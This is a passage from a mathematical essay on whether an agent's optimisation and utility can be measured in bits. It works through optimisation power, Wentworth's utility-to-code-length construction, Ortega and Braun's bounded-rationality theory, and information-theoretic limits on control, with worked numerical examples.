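$$\tfrac14\log_2\frac{1/4}{1/2} + \tfrac34\log_2\frac{3/4}{1/2} \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}.$$

If the robot raises the chance of a tidy room to 3/4, Garrabrant's score is about 0.79 bits. A robot that never fails scores infinity because $q$ assigns zero probability to an outcome that the baseline allows. The code without names for twelve of the slots had an infinite divergence for the same reason. Swapping $p$ and $q$ would make the score for certain success 2 bits, which is also Yudkowsky's score for a tidy room.

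### Six requirements and what they leave

The two researchers then listed what a score based on utilities ought to satisfy. It compares what happens if the agent acts with a baseline, and they asked for the following:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only a little.
- Multiplying every utility by a positive number doesn't change the score.
- Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change it either.
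- If expected utility is the same as under the baseline, the score is zero.
- A higher expected utility gives a higher score.
- If the agent tosses a coin to decide between two actions, its score is the average of theirs, and similarly for other odds.

They added an informal seventh requirement, that the score be interesting and not weird. By "interesting" they meant that it should teach us something that is hard to see from expected utility itself, and by "not weird" they meant that it should not depend on things like an impossible catastrophe.

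It turns out that the first six leave very little to choose. The requirement about coin tosses means that we can give each outcome a number $f(x)$ and get the score by averaging these numbers. The averages have to rank actions in the same order as expected utility does. But von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that two functions whose averages rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their unit and their zero, so $f = cu + b$ for some $c$ above zero. The score must also be zero at the baseline, which fixes $b$. What remains is

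$$\text{score} = c\,\bigl[E_a(u) - E_p(u)\bigr].$$

So a score that meets all six requirements is the gain in expected utility, measured in some unit. For example, we could divide the gain by the difference in utility between the agent's best and worst outcomes. In the example with four outcomes, this gives $6/10$ for guaranteeing the best one. With this unit, an impossible outcome with utility −1,000 does reduce the score to almost nothing.

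Strictly speaking, the six requirements are compatible with each other, at least for agents that aren't indifferent between all outcomes, but they clash with the seventh. This clash is not a theorem, because "interesting" has no definition, and the researchers called their result moderately strong evidence. The factor $c$ can depend on the baseline and on the agent's preferences, and some clever choice of it might be illuminating. But choosing $c$ means choosing a unit for utility, which Ben's behaviour did not determine.

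| Score | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's optimisation power | Continuity, a zero at the baseline, and higher scores for higher expected utility |
| Share measured from the worst outcome | The same three, and it reacts to impossible outcomes |
| Altair's ratio | Independence from the zero of utility |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance | Averaging over coin tosses |
| Gain divided by the range of utilities | None of the six, but it only restates expected utility, and it reacts to impossible outcomes |

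Yudkowsky's score fails three requirements because it was not designed to measure utility. If the marble lies in a random slot and the agent does nothing, the average score is still about 1.23 bits, because the marble is sometimes in a high-ranked slot by luck. If the utility of slot 15 gradually rises to match that of slot 16, the score for slot 16 stays at 4 bits until they tie, then drops to 3. If three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely by default, guaranteeing the middle one scores 0.58 bits. A coin toss between the best and the worst averages 0.79 bits, even though its expected utility is 2 rather than 3.

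Garrabrant's score fails only the averaging condition, because a coin toss between two actions doesn't always score the average of their scores. Leaving the room alone gives it a 1/4 chance of being tidy, and another action raises that chance to 3/4, so tossing a coin to choose between them gives a chance of 1/2. The two actions score 0 and 0.79, which average to about 0.40, but the coin toss scores 0.19. We therefore can't calculate the score by giving each outcome a number and averaging. This seems a reasonable trade-off, because his is the only score in the table that is in bits and always rises when expected utility does.

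The requirements are also open to question. One reader imagined somebody who wants income and could either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, so under the requirements it must score higher, although the robbery seems to demand more optimisation. The reply was that we may want to credit only useful results. Difficulty and benefit are both worth scoring, but a single number can't measure both.

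### Orderings or utility functions?

Altair later came to think that looking for a utility-based score was the wrong starting point. In his view, optimisation is just a system's state moving up an ordering, while utility functions belong to agents. Suppose an agent ranks five states from A (worst) to E (best). It may have to choose between a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of B and a 70 per cent chance of D, and one with a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of E. To choose, it must decide how much better E is than D. Natural selection involves no such choice, because mutations simply arise and some of the organisms die.

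The research group Dovetail defines an optimising system as one that moves up a given ordering of states. A ball rolling into a valley therefore qualifies, and agents are a special case of optimising systems. One problem is that we could take whatever a system did and declare that to be its ordering, much as we can choose a utility function that fits a rock's behaviour. When discussing his *Draft Introduction to Optimization*, Altair accepted that this problem mattered but considered it solved.

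*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* argues that an ordering of states is often not enough to measure optimisation. Even in a world without chance, we have to choose when to assess the state. If we want to judge a whole path, an ordering lets us identify its worst, middle or best state, but not average over its states. When chance is involved, an ordering may not let us compare two agents. Suppose one reaches the best state half the time and the third best otherwise, while another reaches the second best 99 per cent of the time and the fourth best otherwise. We can't tell from the ordering alone which has optimised more.

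Optimisation power can supply the missing numbers, but they depend on the baseline. If there are four states and the baseline makes them equally likely, the first agent averages 1.2 bits and the second 1.0. If the baseline probabilities are instead 10, 2, 78 and 10 per cent, from the best state to the worst, the first averages 1.7 bits and the second 3.0. The second agent now scores higher, though neither the agents' results nor the ranking of the states has changed. If an agent chose between gambles by this score, how much it wanted each state would depend on the baseline.

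Altair's *Draft* of an "optimization toolbox" has a separate measure, counterfactual optimisation, for systems that would move up or down the ordering by default. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* replies that, for choosing between agents, the expected-value version of this measure amounts to maximising an expected value at some fixed time. We are nearly always uncertain about real environments, so on this argument we have to replace the ordering with numbers before we can use it. That seems right for comparing agents under uncertainty, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that a ball can roll downhill, or a species adapt, without anything weighing one gamble against another.

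### Bits that nobody can spend

A measuring stick of utility has to be something an agent can give up. The robot that tidied the room scored 11 bits, but it can't exchange five of them for a new battery, because the bits describe how unlikely the result was. A diner who buys a better pizza has fewer dollars afterwards, but her optimisation power goes up if the baseline made such a good evening unlikely. When Yudkowsky proposed his score, one of the first comments asked how it differed from wealth and power, which also help people reach unlikely goals. The difference is that people can hold wealth and power before they reach a goal and use them to get there.

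The score also cannot reveal preferences, because we need the preferences to calculate it. If the baseline gives every outcome a nonzero probability, optimisation power is an ordinal utility function over certain outcomes. It assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes, and the baseline determines the gaps between those numbers. An observer who can calculate that slot 15 scores 3 bits already knows how the agent ranks the slots, but would still need lotteries or a resource to find out how much more the agent wants slot 16.

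## Can utility be converted into bits?

Optimisation power preserves an agent's ranking of outcomes but not how much better one outcome is than another. In February 2021, Wentworth described a code that preserves both. In this code, states of the world that are better for the agent have shorter descriptions, and differences in length are proportional to differences in utility. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore acts exactly as if it were minimising the expected length of the world's description.

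### Short names for good states

Suppose there are finitely many states and the agent gives each state $x$ a utility $u(x)$. Choose any number $\alpha$ above zero and give each state the probability

$$q(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha u(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y e^{\alpha u(y)}.$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. They aren't a forecast. They describe an imaginary world in which good states are likely, and we need them only to design a code. A code designed for $q$ spends $\log_2(1/q(x))$ bits on state $x$, and

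$$\log_2\frac{1}{q(x)} = \log_2 Z - \frac{\alpha}{\ln 2}\,u(x).$$

If the agent's action gives the states the probabilities $p(x)$, the average length is therefore

$$\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{q(x)} = \log_2 Z - \frac{\alpha}{\ln 2}\sum_x p(x)\,u(x).$$

The last sum is expected utility, and nothing else on the right depends on the action. So the action with the highest expected utility also has the shortest average description.

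If four states have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, and $\alpha = \ln 2$, the exponentials $e^{\alpha u}$ are 1, 2, 4 and 8, which sum to 15. The best state has a probability of 8/15, which corresponds to $\log_2(15/8)$, or 0.91 bits. The worst has a probability of 1/15, which corresponds to $\log_2 15$, or 3.91 bits, so each extra unit of utility reduces the number of bits by one.

KL divergence is the excess of the average length over the entropy, so we can split the average length into two parts:

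$$\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{q(x)} = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q).$$

Wentworth read this as two tasks for the agent, to make the world more predictable and to make it look like $q$. But an agent that is free to choose won't copy $q$. Making sure of the best state gives an entropy of 0 and a divergence of 0.91 bits, while copying $q$ exactly gives a divergence of 0 but an entropy of 1.64 bits, and lowers expected utility from 3 to 2.27. The divergence still determines which state the agent picks, as Wentworth told a reader who remarked that the entropy term seemed to be all that mattered. Every certain state has zero entropy, so only the divergence distinguishes the best state from the worst.

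When the agent can't change the entropy, its goal becomes copying $q$. Suppose it must assign the probabilities 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15 to the four states, and can only choose the order. Assigning higher probabilities to better states reproduces $q$. The reverse order has a divergence of 1.53 bits from $q$.

Wentworth also showed how to describe other problems so that the entropy stays fixed. If the agent can choose whether a coin or a die determines a variable, we imagine that somebody always throws both, and we include both results in the state. The entropy is then $\log_2 12$ bits whichever the agent picks. The construction works but adds less than it seems to, because if the new target treats the 12 combinations of coin and die as equally likely, the divergence in the new description equals the entire average length in the old one.

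### A rate we choose

The derivation doesn't determine $\alpha$. If we double it, the exponentials become 1, 4, 16 and 64, and each unit of utility saves two bits.

| $\alpha$ | Bits per unit of utility | Length for $u=3$ | $u=2$ | $u=1$ | $u=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12\ln 2$ | 0.5 | 1.36 | 1.86 | 2.36 | 2.86 |
| $\ln 2$ | 1 | 0.91 | 1.91 | 2.91 | 3.91 |
| $2\ln 2$ | 2 | 0.41 | 2.41 | 4.41 | 6.41 |

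All three codes rank every lottery over the four states in the same order, so we can't use the agent's choices to pick one of them. Wentworth noted that there is a suitable code for every $\alpha$ above zero, so we have to choose the conversion rate between utility and bits.

Using the same $\alpha$ for everybody wouldn't help us compare Ann with Ben, because rescaling Ben's utility would also rescale every gap in his code.

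The code does set the zero of the scale, because its probabilities must sum to 1, but this zero depends on which states are listed. If we add a fifth state with a utility of 10, at one bit per unit, the code length of the state with a utility of 3 rises from 0.91 bits to 7.02, even if the agent could never reach the new state. Adding a catastrophe with a utility of −1,000 barely changes the original code lengths, because the exponential of its utility is close to zero. In both cases, the differences in code length between the original four states stay the same.

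### Three requirements that force a logarithm

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, then at Cambridge's engineering department, had already connected utility with information from the opposite direction. Wentworth started with utilities and constructed probabilities. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, started with the probabilities of what a system does and asked what reward each event must have. They set three requirements:

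- The reward of an event is a real number.
- Rewards add. The reward of coffee and a croissant is the reward of coffee plus the reward of a croissant given that one has had coffee.
- One event has a higher reward than another exactly when it is more probable.

A second coffee need not be worth as much as the first, since its reward is conditional on having had one. Even so, the requirements leave only one possible form:

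$$r(x) = k\log_2 P(x), \qquad k>0.$$

The proof measures one event's reward in units of another's. Suppose an event with probability 1/2 has a reward of −1. (A certain event has a reward of 0, so less probable events have negative rewards.) Twelve events in a row, each with probability 1/3 given those before it, have a joint probability of 1 in 531,441. This is between the joint probabilities of 19 and 20 events that each have probability 1/2, which are 1 in 524,288 and 1 in 1,048,576. By the third requirement, the reward of the twelve events is therefore between −19 and −20. By the second, each event's reward is a twelfth of that total, so it is between −1.58 and −1.67. Longer runs narrow the range towards $-\log_2 3$, or about −1.585.

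The constant $k$ remains arbitrary, and Ortega and Braun say it only sets the unit. *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (Ortega and Braun, 2010), a longer version of the theory, also allows an arbitrary constant to be added to utility, since only differences in utility matter. The resulting relation between utility and probability is the same as in Wentworth's code.

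The third requirement is the doubtful one, because an agent doesn't always prefer the outcome it is more likely to produce. A clumsy archer misses more often than she hits, but she doesn't prefer missing. One example in the 2009 paper treats a biased coin as an agent. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads has a reward 3.17 bits higher than tails (with $k=1$), though nobody would say the coin prefers heads.

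These rewards also don't behave like expected utilities. The expected utility of ending up in one of two states must lie between the utilities of those states. If the best two of our four states have probabilities of 8/15 and 4/15, their rewards are −0.91 and −1.91. The event that either one happens has a probability of 12/15 and a reward of −0.32, which is higher than both.

With $k=1$, a system's average reward is $\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$, which is minus its entropy and, apart from a constant, its negentropy. Utility and negentropy match here only because the rewards come from the system's own probabilities and not from an agent's preferences.

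Abbas relates utility to probability differently in *Maximum Entropy Utility*. He rescales utilities to run from 0 to 1 and treats the steps between successive options as probabilities. For utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, each of the three steps is 1/3. If we know only the order of the options, he recommends assuming equal steps, which have the highest entropy. This method has no free $\alpha$, because the best and worst options set the unit, as in range normalisation. But its entropy measures how evenly the steps divide the range, and doesn't give a number of bits for each option. The logarithm comes from requiring rewards to add along a chain of events, and Abbas doesn't impose that requirement.

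### When thinking has a price

In Wentworth's result, $\alpha$ affects the length of the code but not what the agent does. Ortega and Braun went on to develop a theory of agents with limited resources, in which the conversion rate affects behaviour. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, consider an agent that begins with default probabilities $p_0$ for its options. By deliberating, it can change them to other probabilities $p$, but the further it moves from the default, the more it pays. It chooses $p$ to maximise

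$$\sum_x p(x)\,u(x) - \tau\,D(p\,\|\,p_0).$$

Here $\tau$ is the price of a bit in units of utility. They call it a temperature because the expression has the same form as free energy in physics. The solution is

$$p(x) \propto p_0(x)\,2^{u(x)/\tau}.$$

If the agent's default is to choose each of our four options equally often, we get these results:

| Price of a bit, $\tau$ | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected utility | Bits spent |
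|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 1.92 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 2.27 | 0.36 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 2.68 | 0.96 |

If each bit the agent uses deducts 1 unit of utility, its expected utility after the deduction is $2.27 - 0.36 = 1.91$. Always choosing the best option would use 2 bits and leave only 1, and not deliberating at all would leave 1.5. The agent becomes an ordinary maximiser as the deduction per bit approaches zero, and its choices approach the default as the deduction rises.

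An observer can now learn something about the rate from the agent's choices. With equal defaults, an agent who chooses one option eight times as often as another values it $3\tau$ more, because $\log_2 8 = 3$. If the theory is true, her choice frequencies give a cardinal scale without money or lotteries.

Choice probabilities reveal only the ratio of utility to temperature, $u/\tau$. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) shows how to change the temperature and adjust the utility function so that behaviour stays the same. For a single decision, the adjustment is a positive affine transformation of the original utilities. Suppose Ann chooses the better theatre seat eight times as often as the ordinary one, and Ben chooses it twice as often. Ann may care three times as much about the seat, or Ben may find it three times as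 hard to think about seats.

### What would fix the price?

Physics offers one possible conversion, through energy, but the energy per bit depends on what the agent has to move. Ortega and Braun describe a molecule in a box at temperature $T$. Confining it to half of the box with a piston removes one bit of uncertainty and requires at least $kT\ln 2$ of work, where $k$ is now Boltzmann's constant. They then imagine storing a bit in the side a coin shows, whether a door is open, or the direction a train faces. Each device has its own conversion factor, and the molecule's is the lowest. Even if we know the energy per bit, we still have to know how much utility the agent would give up for a unit of energy, which is the original measuring problem.

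The conversion rate between utility and bits could also come from a limit on how much information the agent can process. In *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018), the agent maximises expected utility within such a limit, and the limit determines the inverse temperature. For example, an agent that can process at most 0.36 bits when choosing among our four options will behave as if processing each bit reduced its utility by 1 unit. The limit seems to be a fact about the agent that an experimenter could measure.

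However, a fixed limit on bits doesn't give a fixed exchange rate between bits and utility. Under such a limit, the rate is how much utility one more bit would bring in a particular decision, so it can change from one decision to the next. If we replace the options with ones worth 0, 2, 4 and 6 on the same utility scale, the agent still has 0.36 bits to use and chooses the best option just as often, but the rate doubles to 2 units of utility per bit.

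A third approach is to count the options an agent examines. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) models deliberation as drawing options at random until one falls in a target set, and measures difficulty as the base-2 logarithm of the average number of draws. If one option in 1,024 is good enough, the agent needs 1,024 draws on average, so the difficulty is 10 bits. Halving the target set doubles the average to 2,048 draws and raises the difficulty to 11 bits. If every draw takes a second, the eleventh bit takes as long as the first ten together, so subtracting a fixed amount of utility per bit is not equivalent to subtracting a fixed amount per draw.

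A constant exchange rate between utility and bits makes more sense when the agent can search in stages. If it can first find the right group, containing 1/32 of the options, and then the right 1/32 of that group, each stage removes 5 bits and takes 32 draws, for a total of 64. But Ortega and colleagues introduce their search model for large sets without structure, where an agent has no such groups. They also acknowledge that summarising all of an agent's limits in a single temperature is an assumption.

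The agent can't easily set the price by weighing the benefits of further thought against the costs, because this weighing also takes thought, which would have to be weighed in turn, and so on without end. Ortega and colleagues avoid the regress by supposing that the agent tries to maximise utility until something interrupts it. An outside observer can then describe its imperfect choice as a trade-off between utility and the cost of deliberation. On this account, the price per bit is part of the observer's description, and the agent need not have any price in mind.

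### Paperclips without limit

Wentworth's construction assumed finitely many states. A reader objected that many utility functions have no maximum. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, would always prefer one more. But no code can have a length below zero, so an agent that minimises code length seems to need a best possible state.

Wentworth replied that very bad states cause no trouble, because their exponentials are close to zero. Very good ones can make $Z$ infinite. His solution was to set a ceiling of $n$ paperclips and see what happens as the ceiling rises. At one bit per paperclip, $Z = 2^{n+1}-1$, so a state with $x$ paperclips costs

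$$\log_2\bigl(2^{n+1}-1\bigr) - x \approx n + 1 - x \text{ bits}.$$

The four states we began with are the case $n=3$. As $n$ grows, the number of bits each state requires goes to infinity, but a state with ten more paperclips always requires ten fewer bits. We can therefore drop the term that grows and keep the differences. The remaining weights form an improper distribution, one whose total is infinite.

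This is a good answer for comparing outcomes, since only differences in utility were meaningful to begin with. But descriptions no longer have a definite length, and in the split into entropy and KL divergence, the second term is no longer finite. Having a maximum utility doesn't always avoid the problem. Ortega and Braun state a similar result for any countable set of options whose desirability has an upper limit, but the exponentials still have an infinite sum if infinitely many options are equally good.

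### A world that is mostly fine

Another critic imagined a world with $2^{100}$ possible states, so that it takes 100 bits to specify one. An agent dislikes a random quarter of the states, with a utility of 0, and likes the rest equally, with a utility of 1. Specifying one of the states it likes takes

$$\log_2\bigl(\tfrac34\cdot 2^{100}\bigr) = 99.58 \text{ bits}.$$

Giving the agent everything it wants thus removes only 0.42 bits. The critic concluded that the reduction in possibilities need not be proportional to the gain in utility.

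Wentworth considered this a strength, because the small number reflects how easy it is to satisfy an agent that likes three quarters of all states. He added that a change in utility is large or small only by comparison with other changes in the same utility function, whereas an amount of compression is meaningful without such a comparison.

The critic then divided the liked states into two equal groups, with utilities of 1 and 2. The disliked states could have a utility of 0, −100 or $-10^{100}$, and these are different preferences because they lead to different choices between gambles. Yet avoiding the disliked quarter of states removes 0.42 bits in every case. The number of bits is also a poor measure of difficulty. Typing 100 chosen digits picks out one possibility in $10^{100}$, or about 332 bits, while becoming a trillionaire picks out one whole-dollar fortune in about $10^{12}$, or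 40 bits.

Both sides were counting states, as Yudkowsky's optimisation power does, but Wentworth's code gives a different answer. In the earlier example with utilities of 0 and 1, expected utility is 3/4 if all states start out equally likely. Satisfying the agent raises it to 1, so if the code saves $b$ bits per unit of utility, the average description becomes $b/4$ bits shorter. At one bit per unit, the saving is 0.25 bits, because entropy falls by 0.42 bits and KL divergence rises by 0.17. At 1,000 bits per unit, the saving is 250 bits, although the agent and the world are the same.

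## Do bits keep their value when they are passed on or exchanged?

Bits can work as a currency only if one bit is worth about as much as another, whatever rate we choose between utility and bits. A dollar keeps its value when it changes hands, and a bank will exchange it for euros at a known rate. But bits of optimisation shrink as an agent's effects spread through the world, and the rate at which an agent can turn one kind of bit into another varies enormously.

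### The loss over a distance

In May 2022 Wentworth proved that bits of optimisation cannot increase with distance. Let $A$ be an agent's actions, and let $M_1, M_2, \dots$ be layers of variables increasingly far away in space or time. Let $p$ be the distribution over all of them when the agent acts, and $q$ the baseline distribution. Wentworth counted the bits in each layer $M_i$ as the KL divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$ for that layer alone, written $D(M_i)$. He assumed that the agent affects only which actions occur, so the world responds to any given action in the same way under $p$ and $q$.

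The proof uses the chain rule for KL divergence. The divergence for a pair of variables is the divergence for one of them plus the average divergence that remains in the other once we know the first. We can take the two in either order:

$$D(A,M_1) = D(A) + D(M_1\mid A) = D(M_1) + D(A\mid M_1).$$

Because the world responds to each action in the same way, $D(M_1\mid A)=0$. KL divergence is never negative, so $D(A\mid M_1)\ge 0$, and therefore $D(M_1)\le D(A)$. The same argument applies between each layer and the next.

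Suppose a switch is on or off with equal probability under the baseline, and the agent makes sure that it is on. This counts as 1 bit. The switch sends a signal down a line that delivers the wrong value 10 per cent of the time, so the far end reads "on" with probability 0.9, and

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

remain. A second line of the same kind leaves 0.32 bits, and a third leaves 0.20.

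The line doesn't lose a fixed percentage of the bits either. If the agent only raises the chance of "on" to 75 per cent, it starts with 0.19 bits and 0.12 arrive, which is 63 per cent instead of 53. The agent can also use more bits to make the result more reliable. If it sets three switches alike, sends their signals down three such lines and takes the majority, the result is right 97 per cent of the time, so three bits at the near end produce 0.82 bits at the far end.

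One reader applied the theorem to a video game that accepts 10,000 on-or-off inputs a second. The player has an hour and wants every character to die at once. If the baseline is random input, the player's 36 million inputs supply at most 36 million bits. So any outcome the player can reliably bring about must have at least a 1 in $2^{36{,}000{,}000}$ chance of happening under random input.

Another reader imagined sending a remote server a few lines of code that start a superintelligent machine, which then remakes the world. The lines count for few bits, because random typing has a fair chance of producing them, and the remade world can't count for more than the lines do. Wentworth agreed, but said that choosing the machine's goal would take more bits. The count measures how precisely the agent selected a result, so a huge effect can count for few bits.

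### An old law and a missing assumption

Wentworth had assumed that somebody had already proved this result, and a reader pointed out that it is a known form of the second law of thermodynamics that appears in a standard textbook on information theory. The KL divergence between two distributions over a system's states can never rise if both change by the same fixed rules, which may include some randomness. If one distribution is uniform and the rules keep it uniform, this divergence is the other's negentropy, so the other's entropy can never fall.

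The rules can make a uniform distribution non-uniform. If somebody tilts the marble's box so that the marble always rolls into slot 1, its entropy falls to zero. But the marble also rolls into slot 1 under the baseline, so any bits an agent had put into its position are gone.

The same reader thought Wentworth had left out an assumption, because his diagram showed some later layers influencing earlier ones. Suppose the switch feeds a relay that copies it perfectly, and the relay feeds the noisy line. If we call the end of the line $M_1$ and the relay $M_2$, the count rises from 0.53 bits in $M_1$ to 1 bit in $M_2$. Wentworth replied that the direction of influence shouldn't matter as long as each layer carries all the influence between the layers on either side of it. This condition excludes the relay example, because the switch's influence reaches the relay without passing through the end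 of the line. The theorem therefore seems sound, but an observer has to find layers that meet the condition before counting bits.

### A price that goes to infinity

Random input is an odd baseline for a video game, because the game receives no input when the player walks away. No input is a more natural baseline. But even one keystroke then has zero probability under the baseline, so the KL divergence is infinite. The theorem still holds, but it sets no finite limit on how many bits the effects are worth.

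Allowing for accidents makes the count finite, but it still depends on the baseline. Making a keystroke on purpose counts for about 10 bits if the baseline gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening by accident, and about 20 bits if that chance is 1 in a million. One participant suggested that the baseline be a player who acts on instinct without pursuing a goal, but didn't know how to work out what such a player would do. Wentworth agreed that his theorem doesn't cover the choice of baseline.

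### What one observed bit can unlock

An agent can also gain control by observing before it acts. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up. One switch is set at random, and the agent sets the other. If the agent can't see the first switch, the lamp is on half the time whatever the agent does. If it can, it can choose whether the lamp is on. Here one bit of observation gives the agent one bit of optimisation, and Wentworth conjectured that no agent could gain more than one bit of optimisation per bit of observation.

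To make the conjecture exact, he used a measure that doesn't depend on one particular goal. He gave the agent a random goal and counted how many bits an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome alone. An agent that can reliably produce whichever of eight outcomes it is asked for scores 3 bits.

Wentworth soon found a counterexample, building on suggestions from a reader, Yair Halberstadt. A channel carries a million-bit message only if the sender also supplies the correct 50-bit password, which is chosen at random. Otherwise the receiver gets a blank. A sender who has observed the password gets all million bits through, while one who has to guess has a 1 in $2^{50}$ chance of being right and so gets about a billionth of a bit through on average. Observing 50 bits therefore lets the sender transmit a million more, and a longer message would make the gain as large as we like.

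Partial knowledge of the password shows how unsteady the rate is:

| Password bits known | Chance of opening the lock | Average bits that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in $2^{50}$ | about a billionth |
| 30 | about 1 in a million | about 1 |
| 40 | 1 in 1,024 | about 980 |
| 49 | 1 in 2 | about 500,000 |
| 50 | certain | 1,000,000 |

The first bit of the password is worth about a billionth of a bit to the sender, and the last bit is worth half a million bits.

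Wentworth still expected some limit relative to what the agent could do without observing, though this remains a conjecture. An agent that lacks one bit of observation can guess it and be right half the time, so observing that bit should roughly double its optimisation at most. Doubling alone can't be the limit, however, because the agent in the lamp example went from 0 bits to 1, and twice 0 is still 0.

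*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) also concludes that one bit of observation can unlock arbitrarily many bits of optimisation. The essay adds that the agent must know the rules of its world, and that writing out those rules in full takes more bits than the agent ends up controlling. However, the rules might have a much shorter description, so dr s doubted that this was a firm theorem. A bank password is valuable to a thief who doesn't know how the bank's computers work, because somebody has already built the bank.

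### How much entropy feedback can remove

If we measure an agent's success by how much entropy it removes, information does have a maximum price. Engineers call control without observation open-loop control, and control that responds to observations closed-loop or feedback control. A hand brake is open-loop, while a thermostat uses feedback. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that feedback can remove at most one extra bit of entropy for each bit the controller gathers:

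$$H(X) - H(X') \;\le\; \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C).$$

Here $X$ is the system's state before the controller acts, $X'$ is its state afterwards, and $C$ is the controller's choice of action. The mutual information $I(X;C)$ is the average amount by which learning $C$ would reduce uncertainty about $X$. $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ is the most entropy that any single action, chosen without observing $X$, could remove.

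The fuller treatment by Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a short proof. Consider only the occasions on which the controller takes some particular action $c$. On these occasions it does just what a blind controller would do if it always took that action, so it removes at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$. Averaging over all the actions gives

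$$H(X'\mid C) \ge H(X\mid C) - \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}.$$

Forgetting which action the controller took cannot reduce our uncertainty, so $H(X')\ge H(X'\mid C)$. The bound follows because $H(X)-H(X\mid C)$ is the mutual information.

Suppose a controller can either flip a switch or leave it alone. Neither action alone removes entropy, because flipping only swaps the two positions. If the switch is equally likely to be up or down, a controller that sees it can always set it to down, gathering one bit of information and removing one bit of entropy. With a sensor that errs 10 per cent of the time, it gathers 0.53 bits and removes the same amount. But if the switch starts up only 20 per cent of the time, the controller gathers 0.36 bits with the same sensor and removes only 0.25, so a controller may remove less entropy than the theorem's maximum.

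The maximum in $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ is taken over every possible starting distribution, not just the one the agent faces. An example is a dial with 32 positions. If the agent names the dial's current position, the dial goes to zero. If the agent names a wrong one, the dial jumps at random to one of the 31 positions other than zero. Suppose the dial starts in one of two nonzero positions with equal probability, so its entropy is 1 bit. An agent that looks at the dial gains 1 bit of information and can reduce the entropy to 0. An agent that guesses blindly is wrong half the time, which leaves an entropy of 3.48 bits. One observed bit therefore makes a difference of 3.48 bits to the final entropy. The theorem still holds, because no blind action can reduce the entropy of any starting distribution, and the agent that looked removed only 1 bit.

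The theorem doesn't rule out the lock either, for the same reason. If the right password lets an agent clear a million random bits of memory, observing 50 bits can increase the entropy it removes by about a million bits. But a blind agent that always types the same password could also clear the memory if that password happened to be right, so $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ already includes the million bits. An agent is limited to removing at most one bit of entropy per observed bit only when, as with the switch, no blind action can remove entropy from any starting distribution.

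The theorem covers a single observation followed by a single action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports analogous results for the entropy of physical systems under repeated feedback.

### Why utility has no such limit

Touchette and Lloyd said that other applications might need measures other than entropy. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg have extended the analysis to more general convex cost functions. We might therefore hope for a theorem that limits the gain in expected utility to the best blind gain plus the information gathered.

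Such an inequality would hold even without its information term, so we could learn nothing about information from it. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 1 if the switch ends up down and 0 otherwise. If the switch starts up or down with equal probability, seeing it raises expected utility from 1/2 to 1. But a blind agent that always flips the switch gains 1 if the switch starts up. In general, the expected gain is an average over pairs of a starting state and an action. The best pair's gain is at least as large as the average, and a blind agent achieves it if it always takes that action and the system always starts in that state. So the best blind gain over all starting distributions is at least as large as any gain from feedback.

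Entropy behaves differently because it is concave, which means that a mixture of distributions has at least as much entropy as they have on average. The information term in the theorem is exactly this excess:

$$H(X) - \sum_c p(c)\,H(X\mid c) = I(X;C).$$

Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so the difference between the expected utility of a mixture and the average expected utility of its components is always zero. Wentworth's code doesn't change this, because average code length is also linear in the probabilities.

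We could instead compare the agent with a blind one that faces the same starting distribution. Seeing the switch is then worth 1/2, but this gain depends on the unit of utility, so we cannot use a number of bits to bound it until we choose a unit.

Bits do limit the chance of reaching one fixed goal. In 2026, a research fellow at Dovetail proved a theorem which implies that if the best blind agent succeeds with probability $b$, an agent that always succeeds must gather at least $\log_2(1/b)$ bits. For the lock, this minimum is 50 bits, the length of the password. Wentworth's count came to a million bits only because it included every message the sender could have chosen.

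### Limits are not prices

| The agent uses | To get | Most it can get per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Bits in its actions | Bits in distant variables | 1 bit |
| Observed bits | Less entropy, if no blind action can remove any | 1 bit |
| Observed bits | Certain success at one fixed goal | 1 bit of improbability overcome |
| Observed bits | A choice among many outcomes | No fixed limit |
| Observed bits | Expected utility | No limit without a unit of utility |

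Even where there is a limit, an observer can use it only to work out the minimum number of bits the agent put into its actions. If a distant variable carries 0.53 bits of optimisation, the agent must have put in at least 0.53 bits, but it may have put in 1 bit or 100.

Conjoint measurement can allow for varying rates, so they wouldn't by themselves rule out bits as a measure of utility. But the method requires that a resource's value not depend on the thing it measures, and observed bits often fail this condition. The 50 bits of the password are worth a great deal to an agent who wants to send a message through that channel, and nothing to an agent who wants to open a different lock. Bits of information about different things are different goods measured in the same unit, like kilograms of gold and kilograms of sand, so they aren't interchangeable the way dollars are.

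## Why is negentropy a candidate?

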